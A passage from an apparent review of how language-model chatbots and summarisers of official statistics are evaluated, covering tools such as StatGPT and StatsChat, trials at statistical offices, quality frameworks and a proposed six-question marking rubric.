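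The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably. Their answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, in one of which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. They repeatedly gave outdated information, sometimes presenting an old figure as current or not accounting for a change in policy.

Several chatbots also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations, the same mistake as with the energy price cap. The Open Data Institute found it too, when Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland. Chatbots could often make this mistake with official statistics, since many UK figures cover only England, or England and Wales.

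Daily repetition catches errors that a single check would miss. If a chatbot gets a figure right on nine days out of ten, a single check has a 90% chance of finding no error, while ten weeks of daily checks would find about seven. Consistency needs careful marking when the statistic is regularly updated. The correct unemployment rate changes on the day of a new release, so a chatbot that gave the same figure throughout the ten weeks would be consistent but usually out of date.

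### StatGPT

Tebrake and colleagues recommend having an ordinary chatbot narrow the question step by step, from the topic to a particular dataset and then to the figures. Nellis replied "why not do it yourself?" when Furness told Research Live that a user might need several attempts at the question.

As a longer-term solution, the IMF developed an assistant called StatGPT with the software company EPAM. A language model translates the user's question into a query in SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistical data, rather than recalling the figure or finding it on a web page. For the question about 1973, the query would specify the country, the GDP measure, the type of change and the four quarters. The statistical agency's database returns the matching values, and a language model uses them to write the answer.

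This design avoids several of the errors in the tests above. A query can't return an invented number, and a database that holds only the current series would have returned 4.9% for the first quarter of 1973, not the old 5.0%. The IMF says in its summary that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time". That's plausible if the query is right, which still depends on the model.

Choosing the right measure can be hard. Tebrake gives the example of a request for "economic growth and inflation indicators", for which his slides list eleven measures that might be relevant and twenty places to look for them. Inflation alone could mean, for example, the change in the consumer price index, in a chained version of that index or in the GDP deflator. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that if the data are poorly described, a system may take "inflation" to mean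 whichever indicator is easiest to find. It may also return the wrong unit or period. The user would then get a real published figure that answers a different question, much as Rajpurohit and colleagues' assistant gave a growth rate for the wrong company. An assistant could reduce the risk by asking which measure the user wants, or at least by naming the series in its answer.

The model also chooses the wording. It could still copy a figure wrongly, although a program that inserts the retrieved values into the text would prevent that. It's harder to stop the model from writing that unemployment "rose" when the change is smaller than its margin of error. The query can return a margin of error or a caveat only if the agency has stored it with the series, so in the invented release, a warning about survey response that appeared only in the text would not reach the model.

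It isn't clear how often StatGPT chooses the right series. According to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*, more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 on eight public datasets, but statisticians may be unusually good at naming the series they want. In 2025 Nellis and Furness had seen only demonstrations, and the tool wasn't yet connected to the two UK services that could supply national data. A more demanding test would use the vague questions that the public asks, and count an exact figure from the wrong series as an error.

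## Trials and evaluations inside statistical organisations

Statistical organisations have built many tools around language models, including StatGPT. Their reports on these tools usually describe the design in detail but give hardly any information about accuracy. None of the organisations seems to have published an error rate for summaries of its own releases.

### A summariser from a two-day hackathon

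*WP12 LLM prototype A* (Engdahl, 2026) describes the tool closest to this subject. Staff from several national statistical offices built it at a two-day hackathon in Lisbon in June 2025 as part of AIML4OS, an EU-funded project on AI in official statistics. A user uploads a statistical report as a PDF. The program extracts the text, indexes it for search, and has a language model write one short summary in the local language and another in English.

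The team judged the prototype highly reusable but had no time for a formal benchmark. Engdahl leaves evaluation to later stages of the project. The project's code repository, *Work Package 12 (WP12)*, lists only the hackathon prototypes, with other outputs to follow.

A benchmark should look closely at the search step, because the summary could lack the warning about survey response if the program gives the model only selected passages. The second language also creates more chances for error, since many European languages write 4.2% as 4,2 %. A simple program could compare the figures in the two summaries and flag any that differ, but it would miss mistakes that both versions share.

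### A vote on summaries at the Bank of Italy

*BankGPT* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2026) compared model summaries with official ones by asking readers which they preferred. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both now very old, summarised five sections of the Bank of Italy's *Economic Bulletin* from April 2023. In February 2024, 175 of the bank's economics and statistics staff compared pairs of summaries, and some pairs included the official one. The survey told them that models had written all the texts. They chose the better text on fluency, relevance and consistency (here meaning factual accuracy).

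Biancotti and colleagues found no clear overall preference. The official summaries did slightly better on consistency and fluency but worse on relevance. Many respondents had helped write the *Bulletin*, and among those who hadn't, the official summaries were the least popular.

Such a vote reveals little about errors, as the texts themselves show. None of the five official summaries gives a rate or amount, so none could misstate one. The staff preferred the models' summaries of the sections on prices and financial markets, which do give figures. Llama 2 wrote that "harmonized" inflation had fallen to 8.2%. GPT-3.5 gave the same figure without that word, which distinguishes the EU's common measure from Italy's own index. On financial markets, the official summary reports that government bond yields fell sharply after bank failures in March 2023, while Llama 2's reports that they edged up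 in March. Both could be right for different periods, but their readers would come away with opposite trends.

### Assistants that answer from official reports

StatsChat is an experimental tool that uses ONS publications to answer questions. The ONS Data Science Campus' *Using large language models (LLMs) to improve website search experience with StatsChat* describes the original design. The program splits everything the ONS has published since 2016 into pieces of about 1,000 characters and finds the ones closest in meaning to the question. A small Google model, Flan-T5-Large, then paraphrases them to write an answer.

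StatsChat's developers report a clear improvement over the website's existing search, but give an example instead of scores. In the example, a user asks how many people watched the King's coronation, and StatsChat finds the right bulletin and answers that 59% reported "watching (or planning to watch)" it. The answer keeps the important qualifier in parentheses but leaves out which group the 59% refers to. The tool did worse on broad questions such as "are we in recession?", and the developers acknowledge that they haven't tested it enough to rule out hallucinations.

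The code repository, ONS's *statschat app*, mentions an evaluation on a small number of test questions and describes the current settings as initial guesses. One of these settings limits results to documents whose cosine distance from the question is 2.0 or less, but it has no effect because cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, can never exceed 2. The model may therefore receive three irrelevant documents when the ONS has published nothing on the subject, and it then has to detect, without help from the filter, that it can't answer.

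The ONS has since worked on StatsChat with Kenya's statistical office. A course that uses the tool, *LLMs, RAG, and why they matter for official statistics* (2026), warns that retrieving documents doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Its worked example is a question about the inflation rate in March 2025. The answer without documents is 5.8%, and the answer with documents is 6.2%, up from 5.8% in February. The slides call the first answer "slightly inaccurate", which understates the error, because the answer gives February's rate for March and so misses the increase.

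Insee, France's statistical office, tested a similar assistant on 62 questions from its experts. In the slides *Challenges and insights in developing and evaluating RAG assistants* (2025), its team reported that generic metrics were not very useful and chose three simpler measures: how often the assistant invents facts or references, whether it finds the right page, and whether users are satisfied. The slides don't give a hallucination rate. Even if none of the 62 answers contained a hallucination, the true rate could still be about 5%.

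The first users were mostly positive, but complained that the assistant found outdated papers. The team had also left out tables, which are hard to split and to interpret out of context. In a statistical release, many figures and most margins of error appear only in tables.

### The builders' view

At Statistics Netherlands, 50 employees tried an in-house chat assistant that can summarise texts, among other things. Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel (2025), in *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change*, report its response times and the results of a user questionnaire, and conclude that users were generally satisfied. User satisfaction is weak evidence that summaries are accurate, because a user who is given 4.4% instead of 4.2% will usually be satisfied unless they check the figure.

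Reports like these are good evidence that an office can run such a tool on its own computers, and they often describe what went wrong. Developers have little reason to invent problems, so the outdated papers at Insee and the recession question at the ONS are quite believable. Claims of success need more caution, because the people making them chose the examples, know how to phrase a question, and usually want the project to continue. Engdahl writes that the hackathon prototypes demonstrated possible efficiency gains, although nobody had compared them with existing methods. Offices that drop a tool are also unlikely to write about it, so the published cases look better than the average attempt.

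### The Australian evaluation framework

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) has a more systematic plan, which it described in June 2026 in *Methodological News, June Quarter 2026*. The framework covers chatbots, summarisation tools and programs that assign statistical codes. Its criteria come in three groups:

- **Quality:** relevance to the context, clarity, grounding in the source, and tone.
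- **Performance:** accuracy, response time and cost.
- **Safety and ethics:** confidentiality and detection of toxic content.

An expert first designs scenarios with users who differ in education, language and tone. A language model turns the scenarios into questions with correct answers, and the tool under test answers the questions. A second model then scores those answers against the correct ones, using metrics the expert selected. The ABS has published no scoring scale, pass mark or results.

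The weak point is the answer key. A model writes it, and the ABS doesn't mention anyone checking it. If that model misreads a table, the judge will mark a correct answer as wrong, and will pass the tool under test if it makes the same mistake. Hand-checking a sample of the answer key and of the judge's verdicts would show how often this happens.

Questions with fixed answers could work well for evaluating summaries. For example, an expert could ask for the margin of error on the quarterly change, and the evaluator could check whether the summary alone supplies it. That would catch omissions, which most metrics miss.

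The same newsletter describes a test of two ways to give a model ABS tables. One turned the tables into searchable text. The other stored them as a knowledge graph, a database that links variables and regions, and queried it. The graph was more accurate on lookups and rankings, while the text version could answer more of the questions that compared or described regions. The ABS gives no figures for either result. It first had to rework variable names, multi-level headings and reference markers because they were designed for people rather than programs.

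### Charts from Dutch statistics

Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, did publish scores. The team, which included an employee of Statistics Netherlands, had models write code that draws charts from the office's data. The 25 requests ranged from cheese production to seasonally adjusted turnover in the wood industry. Human evaluators then answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each result. Eight concerned the chart's appearance, seven the code and seven the data, such as whether the model had chosen the right columns and filters. The table shows the average scores out of 10:

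| Model | Data | Code | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.86 | 8.00 | 5.95 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.91 | 8.23 | 5.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5.71 | 8.63 | 5.85 |
| GPT-4o | 6.00 | 7.94 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.00 | 7.77 | 7.05 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.69 | 8.23 | 6.90 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.74 | 8.57 | 7.00 |
| o1 | 7.37 | 8.97 | 7.50 |
| o1 with design advice | 7.03 | 8.91 | 7.80 |
| Claude 3.7 with feedback loop | 9.43 | 9.83 | 8.90 |
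| Claude 3.7 with both | 9.43 | 9.71 | 9.05 |

All eight models without extra help did worse on data than on code. Code that runs can still plot the wrong rows. With a feedback loop, Claude 3.7 could run its code, look at the chart and try again. Suleymanli and colleagues conclude that such systems can already reach the necessary accuracy. But they didn't test Claude 3.7 without the loop, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model.

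The score of 9.43 for data is also weak evidence that the charts used the right tables, because none of the seven data questions covers the choice of table. A search program picked a table for each request, and its first choice was the intended one in only 9 of 25 cases. The team used the first choices anyway because it considered most of the other 16 good alternatives.

Adding up yes-or-no answers can also hide a fatal error. Asked for a chart of newborn boys and girls by region in the Caribbean Netherlands, Claude 3.5 drew a single average for the whole territory. The chart didn't answer the request, yet it passed 19 of the 22 questions, including the one on whether it covered the request in full. A summary with the wrong headline figure could score just as well on a checklist that gives every item the same weight.

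With the feedback loop, Claude 3.7 tended to add things to charts. For example, it shaded the 2008–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic on a chart of industrial turnover, although the request mentioned neither. The shading may help readers, but it also suggests a cause that the turnover data can't establish. Suleymanli and colleagues worry that the charts became too complicated for the public, but their scoring did not account for this.

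### Country reports at the IMF

The largest of these tests is from the IMF, which regularly reviews its member countries' economies in Article IV reports. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) had OpenAI models read these reports and fill in a questionnaire that IMF economists had also completed. It included 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report covers climate-related financial risks, and ratings from 1 to 4 of how well the report deals with links between the financial sector and the economy.

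On the yes-or-no questions for 2024, GPT-5 agreed with the economists 81.3% of the time, o1 80.6% and GPT-4.1 76.3%. For 2022 and 2023, the three models' rates were between about 72% and 79%. These rates are hard to judge because the study does not report how often two economists would agree with each other or how common "yes" answers were. Some of the disagreement is probably random, since GPT-4.1 gave the same answer only 93% of the time when it repeated the task on 35 reports.

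The ratings were too favourable. Ganum and Atashbar count a rating as accurate if the model and the economists both gave at least 3, or both gave less. By this measure, the three models were right for 71–75% of the 2024 reports. The best of them, o1, had an accuracy of 75%, a precision of 71% and an F1 of 80%. Per 100 reports, these scores imply roughly the following:

| | o1 rated high | o1 rated low |
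|---|---|---|
| Economists rated high | 50 | 5 |
| Economists rated low | 20 | 25 |

The model gave high ratings to 20 of the 45 reports that the economists rated low. An office that used a similar model to find its weaker summaries could miss almost half of them.

Ganum and Atashbar suggest that training models to be helpful may discourage criticism, or that the models give too much credit for mentioning a topic. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes counted any mention of a country's vulnerability to climate change as coverage of climate-related financial risk, though the newer models distinguished the two better. A model judging summaries might make the same mistake and pass one that mentions survey response without explaining that it makes the estimate less reliable. Ganum and Atashbar saw no significant outright fabrication, but they didn't count how many figures were wrong.

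### How many offices use these tools

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe surveyed 37 national and four international organisations in 2024. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports that 71% were using or testing generative AI for coding, 46% for texts such as press releases, and 39% for analysis, which includes writing reports. The 39% is about 16 organisations, but analysis also covers tasks like summarising news articles, so fewer may have been summarising their own statistics.

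Two years later, regular use still seems rare, at least in the UK. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees the country's official statistics, finds in *Innovation and regulatory evolution* that AI use remains limited and consists mostly of research, testing and administrative support. The OSR also says that nobody has a complete picture of how much AI the statistical system uses.

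Some offices could measure accuracy with little extra work. Choi and colleagues report that Statistics Canada has experimented with models that draft reports from census data, with people then reviewing the drafts for accuracy. If the reviewers recorded each wrong figure and missing caveat before correcting it, the office could calculate the error rate that these trials lack.

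## Official-statistics quality frameworks as evaluation criteria

A quality framework is a published set of dimensions, such as accuracy, coherence and clarity, that statistical offices and regulators use to assess official statistics. These frameworks seem a natural source of criteria for marking summaries because they deal with revisions, definitions and caveats, which general summarisation metrics mostly ignore. But they were designed for the production of statistics, so some of the dimensions need to be redefined before anyone can apply them to a paragraph of text.

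### What the frameworks cover

The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005. According to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Code of practice of European Statistics*, it was revised in 2011 and 2017 and now has 16 principles on institutions, processes and outputs. The five output principles are relevance; accuracy and reliability; timeliness and punctuality; coherence and comparability; and accessibility and clarity. Impartiality and objectivity form a separate principle, grouped under institutions because they concern how an office behaves.

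The current British code, the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), has ten standards grouped under trustworthiness, quality and value, each with a list of required practices. Some of these practices could go almost unchanged into a prompt for a summariser. For example, producers must keep their communication balanced, explain how uncertainty affects the use of an estimate, say how consistent the figures are with related statistics, and point out likely misinterpretations.

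The same code has a new part on the public use of statistics, which fits summaries even better because a model that summarises a release does much the same job as a press officer. It covers the press releases, speeches and social media posts in which public bodies pass on figures. These bodies must not cherry-pick figures, take them out of context or place "undue certainty" on them, and they should explain the main limitations and cite the source. The rules don't bind a company that runs a chatbot, but they do matter to a statistical office that publishes AI-written summaries. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* (2026) confirms that the Code applies when producers use AI to communicate official statistics.

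The US framework comes from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM), a group of statisticians from government agencies. FCSM's *A Framework for Data Quality* (2020) has 11 dimensions in three domains:

| Domain | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Utility | Relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality, granularity |
| Objectivity | Accuracy and reliability, coherence |
| Integrity | Scientific integrity, credibility, computer and physical security, confidentiality |

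The committee includes clear and unbiased presentation in its definition of objectivity, rather than treating clarity and impartiality as separate dimensions. The framework covers reports and tables as well as data files. It advises giving analysts a description of every significant quality problem, and occasional users a short account of the most consequential ones. The advice for occasional users is close to the Government Statistical Service's criterion of "profound impact", and would work equally well as a rule for what a summary has to keep.

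The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* is the most general of these documents. It contains ten principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Principle 3 commits statistical agencies to giving information on their sources, methods and procedures so that people can interpret the data correctly. Principle 4 entitles agencies to comment on misinterpretation and misuse. The UK code goes further and requires producers to monitor how others use their statistics and to challenge notable misuse. Chatbot answers are hard to monitor because they are private, but an office can ask the chatbots the same questions itself, as Full Fact did.

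### Six questions for marking a summary

The rubric below is original to this reference. It draws on the frameworks, but no statistical office has adopted it and nobody has validated it. Other schemes also build on a field's own standards. The one Williams used for clinical-trial summaries, for example, draws partly on CONSORT, the reporting rules for trials. The rubric has two questions about accuracy because a summary can give the correct figure but omit its margin of error, or report the margin correctly but get the figure wrong.

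| Dimension | Question for the marker | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: value and unit | Does every figure match the release or follow correctly from it, in the right unit? | "Unemployment rose 5%." |
| Accuracy: interval | Does the summary give the headline figure's margin of error, and treat a change smaller than its own margin as unclear? | "Unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points." |
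| Timeliness | Does every figure have the right period, and does it come from the latest vintage in the release? | "The rate went from 4.1% to 4.2%." |
| Coherence | Does every figure keep its definition and population, and do comparisons use figures that are comparable? | "4.2% of adults were unemployed." |
| Clarity | Does the summary explain, in plain words, each caveat that changes what the figures can support? | "Readers should exercise caution." |
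| Impartiality | Is the summary free of causes, judgements and slant that the release doesn't contain? | "High interest rates pushed unemployment to 4.2%." |

Accuracy and timeliness mean something different here from what they mean in the frameworks. FCSM defines accuracy as the closeness of an estimate to the true value, whereas in the rubric it means only that the summary agrees with the release. Timeliness normally means the length of time between an event and the publication of data about it. A summary can't change that delay, so here timeliness means that the reader can tell which period and vintage the figures belong to. Coherence needs less adjustment because it already concerns common definitions and comparability. The failing example in the table gives the rate the wrong denominator.

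Seven of the 11 US dimensions drop out as criteria for judging summaries. Punctuality is the gap between the planned and actual release dates. Computer security, confidentiality and scientific integrity are the responsibility of the office that collects the data, although confidentiality would matter if someone gave a model unpublished figures. Credibility depends on the producer's qualifications and record, so a summary can't have it independently, although naming the office would help readers judge the figure. Granularity is the amount of detail available, such as by region or age group, and summaries are meant to omit most of it. Relevance applies to texts only once the evaluator knows who the reader is and what they want to know. FCSM lists methods for assessing relevance among the topics that need more research, even for data.

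A rubric could also treat a missing margin of error as a fault of completeness. *Relevance is not enough* (2026), which describes a system for answering scientific questions with serious consequences, does this, arguing that an answer can't be complete if it hides its own limits. This is a good reason to require the margin, as the rubric here does. But a single completeness score would not show an office whether its summaries were losing margins of error, regional detail or response warnings, each of which needs a different remedy.

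Before marking begins, someone has to list the caveats and intervals that a summary should keep, and update the list for each release. In the UK's Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, the response rate was 16.7% in early 2024 and 33.4% in early 2026, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation. A warning that was essential in 2024 might need different wording in 2026, and a marker using the old list would penalise the wrong summaries.

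Each summary gets six verdicts, one per question, with no total score. A total could hide a fatal error, as it did in the test of charts from Dutch statistics. A statistical office can instead report the share of summaries that fail each question. This could separate wrong figures from missing margins of error and from missing warnings, which most of the published error rates do not do.

### Scoring two faulty summaries

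One faulty summary is the sound summary of the invented release with a single change, 4.4% in place of 4.2%. The other has no wrong figures at all, but lacks the margin of error and the response warning:

> "The unemployment rate rose by 0.2 percentage points to 4.2% in June to August, from a revised 4.0% in the previous quarter."

For comparison, the table also scores a sound summary in different words:

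> "Between June and August, about 4.2% of the workforce had no job, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. The revised rate for the previous quarter was 4.0%, which is too close to tell whether the rate changed. Many people did not reply, so the estimate may be off by more than the margin of error."

ROUGE and the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI) need a reference summary, and the original sound summary serves as one. The QHI values come from the published formula, with dates excluded.

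| | Wrong digit | Missing context | Sound paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: value and unit | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Accuracy: interval | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Timeliness | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Coherence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clarity | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Impartiality | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| QHI | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

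Both versions of ROUGE rank the sound paraphrase last. QHI gives the summary with the wrong digit the same score it would give the reference, because 4.4% is within 5% of 4.2%. It also scores the other two summaries equally, because each contains three figures that appear in both the release and the reference.

An entailment metric might be better at detecting the wrong digit. But the summary with missing context would probably still pass when compared with the whole release, because 4.2 is more than 4.0 and every figure in the sentence is correct.

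The comparison favours the rubric because the errors from the invented release shaped the wording of its questions, so it was bound to catch them. The example shows what the six questions measure that the metrics don't. It can't show whether two markers would agree on real summaries, or whether the rubric would find errors nobody had thought of.

### Misuse without a wrong number

Better evidence that these dimensions matter comes from the errors that regulators actually deal with. The Office for Statistics Regulation describes four kinds of problem from its recent casework:

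- The presentation of a modelled estimate in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry risked over-interpretation because it lacked caveats.
- More than one measure was available for the Welsh Government's apprenticeships target, and earlier reporting had used a different one.
- Claims about changes to business rates, a property tax on firms, didn't make clear whether they meant the tax rates or business rates more broadly.
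- Politicians compared NHS waiting times between UK nations that define and collect them differently.

None of the four descriptions mentions a wrong number, so a program that looked up each figure in its source could have passed all four claims. Under the rubric, the modelled estimate would fall under clarity and the accuracy of intervals, and the other three mainly under coherence. The regulator chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each problem is. People made these claims, not models, but in the BBC's audit, chatbots made a similar mistake with the energy price cap.

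In its 2026 article, the OECD argues more broadly for applying standards of this kind to AI output, because quality now depends on the whole information chain, from the statistical office to the person reading a chatbot's answer, and not only on the data. A figure that is accurate in the release can be misleading by the time it reaches that person, who may not learn which institution produced it. The OECD therefore wants statistical offices to monitor this "last mile", meaning how others reformulate their statistics after publication.

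The principle seems right. If low survey response limits what a rate can support, it does so just as much in a summary, and someone who reads only the summary has no other way to learn that response was low. The article's evidence is less relevant than its argument. One of its main examples is a study in which 48% of the regression coefficients estimated from AI-generated survey answers differed significantly from those estimated from real people's answers. That is a good reason not to replace respondents with models, but summarising a release is a different task. The OECD also makes statistical offices responsible for a chain they mostly don't control, since they can rewrite their own releases and publish corrections but can't make a private assistant repeat a footnote.

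### Proposals from US statisticians

Some members of the committee behind the US framework have proposed extending it to AI. In *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) observe that many users now get data through a model, which selects and combines figures differently from a human analyst. They want agencies to publish data that are "machine-understandable" as well as machine-readable. A machine-readable file lets a program find the number 4.2, but to use the number properly, the program also needs the unit, a description of the variable and the date of the last update.

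The plan is a series of experiments. An agency would first ask several chatbots for figures such as the latest unemployment rate, and record which answers were wrong and what might have caused the errors. It would then improve how one or two important datasets are described and accessed, and assess whether the changes had worked.

The paper reports no results and has no scale for marking answers. It uses the framework mainly to judge the data and their descriptions, and assesses answers with ordinary checks of accuracy and sources. It therefore supports the idea that the dimensions still matter when people get statistics through a model, but it doesn't test them as marking criteria.

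NISS's *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026), an account of a webinar by the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, describes early work on this plan. A team connected models directly to two US government data sources, one on local health and one on federal spending. With subject experts, the team wrote a set of questions and compared the models' answers with and without the connection. The account gives no scores, and the speakers wanted further evaluation.

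*When AI Enters Federal Statistics* (Webb, 2026) compares the FCSM framework with an AI risk management guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both documents apply to federal agencies that use AI in statistics, but neither refers to the other. Webb links the 11 FCSM dimensions to the 72 subcategories of the NIST framework in a table called a crosswalk, and finds gaps in both frameworks. The corrected crosswalk has 104 links, or about 13% of the 792 possible pairs if each link joins one dimension to one subcategory.

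Gaps are to be expected, because the FCSM committee was writing about data and NIST about systems. An office that relied on either document alone would probably miss something. For marking summaries, the crosswalk has the same limitation as the frameworks themselves: a marker who knows that two dimensions correspond still doesn't know when a summary fails. The links are also matters of judgement. The corrected version differs from the first by one link, to relevance, which Webb decided was false.

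### The Census "pragmatics" project

Webb has also tested model answers against criteria from these frameworks, which is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. Webb (2026), in *Pragmatics*, uses "pragmatics" to mean expert advice on whether a figure is fit for a particular use, given when a model needs it. One example is the rule that one-year and five-year survey estimates are not directly comparable.

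Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 39 questions about US Census Bureau data under three conditions. Fifteen were routine, such as the median household income in a named county. The other 24 contained some difficulty. One asked for the population of "Washington", which could be the state or the capital, and another asked what the ten-yearly census shows about incomes, a subject it no longer covers. The model could query the Census Bureau's data in every condition, but the guidance differed:

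| Condition | Guidance on methods |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Retrieval | The passages most similar to the question, from 354 pages of official guides in 311 pieces |
| Pragmatics | Relevant items from a set of 36 short pieces of expert advice, based on the same 354 pages |

Three language models from different companies then compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and decided which answer was better on each of five criteria. According to *Consultation Quality Score (CQS) Rubric Specification* (Webb, 2026), the scoring scheme puts the FCSM and NIST frameworks into practice.

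Answers with the expert advice did better than the control answers (Cohen's d = 1.44) and better than those with retrieved passages (d = 0.92). Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. Of the five criteria, the communication of uncertainty improved most (d = 1.35 against the control).

A large d here means the judges consistently preferred one kind of answer. It doesn't measure how good the answers were or how many left out a margin of error. A model that mentioned uncertainty badly could beat one that never mentioned it, and the difference would look the same as the difference between an adequate answer and an excellent one.

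A separate automatic check compared the claims in each answer with what the Census database had returned. It gave a "fidelity" of 91.2% with expert advice, 74.6% with retrieved passages and 78.3% in the control condition. Claims that the program couldn't trace also lowered the score, so the shortfall from 100% is not an error rate. Among the claims it could check fully, 99.7%, 98.9% and 100% were correct, respectively, so the model copied figures almost perfectly in all three conditions. The expert advice improved the information around the figures, which quality frameworks cover but number checks don't.

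There are reasons to doubt the size of the improvement. Webb chose the 36 pieces of advice partly by searching for passages that matched the FCSM framework, then scored the answers with criteria based on the same framework. The model therefore had something close to the marking criteria when it wrote the answers with expert advice. The prompt for those answers also required the model to consult the advice before doing anything else, whereas the retrieval prompt only told it to use the passages where they applied. Some of the gap between those two conditions could come from this difference in instructions rather than the quality of the advice. No human experts marked the answers in this comparison, so the result also depends on the judges' understanding of statistics.

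Webb describes the five criteria in two ways, and only the communication of uncertainty appears in both. The other four are hard to interpret because they are accuracy, completeness, clarity and the avoidance of harm in one version, but choice of source, sound methods, correct definitions and traceability in the other.

The project is also less official than its subject suggests. Webb (2026), *Building with MCP, Agentic Systems, and Open Data*, a set of slides for an event on AI in federal statistics, includes a disclaimer that the opinions do not reflect the views of the Census Bureau. The task also differed from summarising, because the model answered questions with the help of a database. A model writing a summary already has the margin of error in its source text, so leaving it out would be a different failure from not knowing that it matters. The results are a good reason to try expert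 advice in a summarising prompt, but they can't show how much it would help.

### Weights, thresholds and markers

The frameworks don't assign weights to their dimensions, so it isn't obvious which of the two faulty summaries above is worse, even though one fails a single question and the other fails two. The summary that omits the margin is better for someone who wants to cite the unemployment rate, because its 4.2% is correct. The one with the wrong digit is better for someone deciding whether the labour market has weakened, because it explains that the change is too small to show a rise. US guidance links the required quality of data to their use, and FCSM likewise says that higher-impact uses need better data. An office would have to decide what quality its summaries need for their uses, ideally by choosing in advance which failures are serious enough to stop publication.

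The one pass mark in official statistics is accreditation. The Office for Statistics Regulation awards it to UK statistics that comply with the Code, and can withdraw it. Suspensions and cancellations rose from 4 in 2023/24 to 23 in 2025/26, so the standards can lead to real decisions. But accreditation covers a whole set of statistics, including the data and methods, and follows a detailed review. Nobody could repeat that review for every summary a model writes, and a release's accreditation gives no information about the quality of a summary of it.

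Markers also need training. The US Census Bureau, for example, publishes margins of error for its main household survey at the 90% confidence level. A margin of ±0.3 at 90% is about ±0.36 at 95%, but most people would miss the error if a summary reported the 0.3 as a 95% margin. Coherence is even harder to mark, because the marker has to know that employment and unemployment rates have different denominators. America's DataHub, a research consortium that works with US federal data, calls expert review of test questions and answers essential. It also says an evaluation should allow for more than one valid route to an answer, which a fixed marking scheme can easily rule out.

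Trained markers won't always agree either. In *Relevance is not enough*, two annotators scored answers for completeness, including how openly the answers stated uncertainty, and reached reasonable agreement (a kappa of 0.65). They disagreed mainly about unexplained jargon and poorly reported uncertainty. In the rubric, these fall under clarity and the accuracy of intervals, so an evaluator should expect most disputes there and few over values and periods.

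A model judge would be cheaper, but giving it the rubric may not be enough, since a full list of error types hardly helped the judges that Ramnath and colleagues tested. The questions on values and periods have definite answers, so a program or a model could mark them after some hand-checking. Deciding whether a caveat changes what the figures can support takes judgement, so people should probably mark that question until someone has tested a model judge on it.

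Evaluators could instead ask experts which of two summaries is better, without using a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on legal work. On a measure based on single judgements, direct comparison identified the intended better answer more reliably than rubric scores did (0.669 against 0.542), and it took less than half the time. The pattern was the same for human and model markers. These results favour direct comparison when the aim is to choose the better of two systems. But a preference doesn't show how many summaries have a wrong figure, or whether both summaries in a pair have left out the same warning. The Bank of Italy's staff vote had the same limitation.

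No published study appears to have tested whether the frameworks make better criteria than general metrics by scoring the same summaries of statistical releases both ways and checking which scores agree better with expert statisticians. The nearest evidence is again from clinical trials, where an entailment metric failed to track the marks that Williams's annotator gave for unsupported claims, but that result covers only one metric and one kind of error. A proper comparison would need several statisticians to find the errors in a few hundred summaries first, without using the rubric, so that the rubric's definitions didn't decide the outcome.
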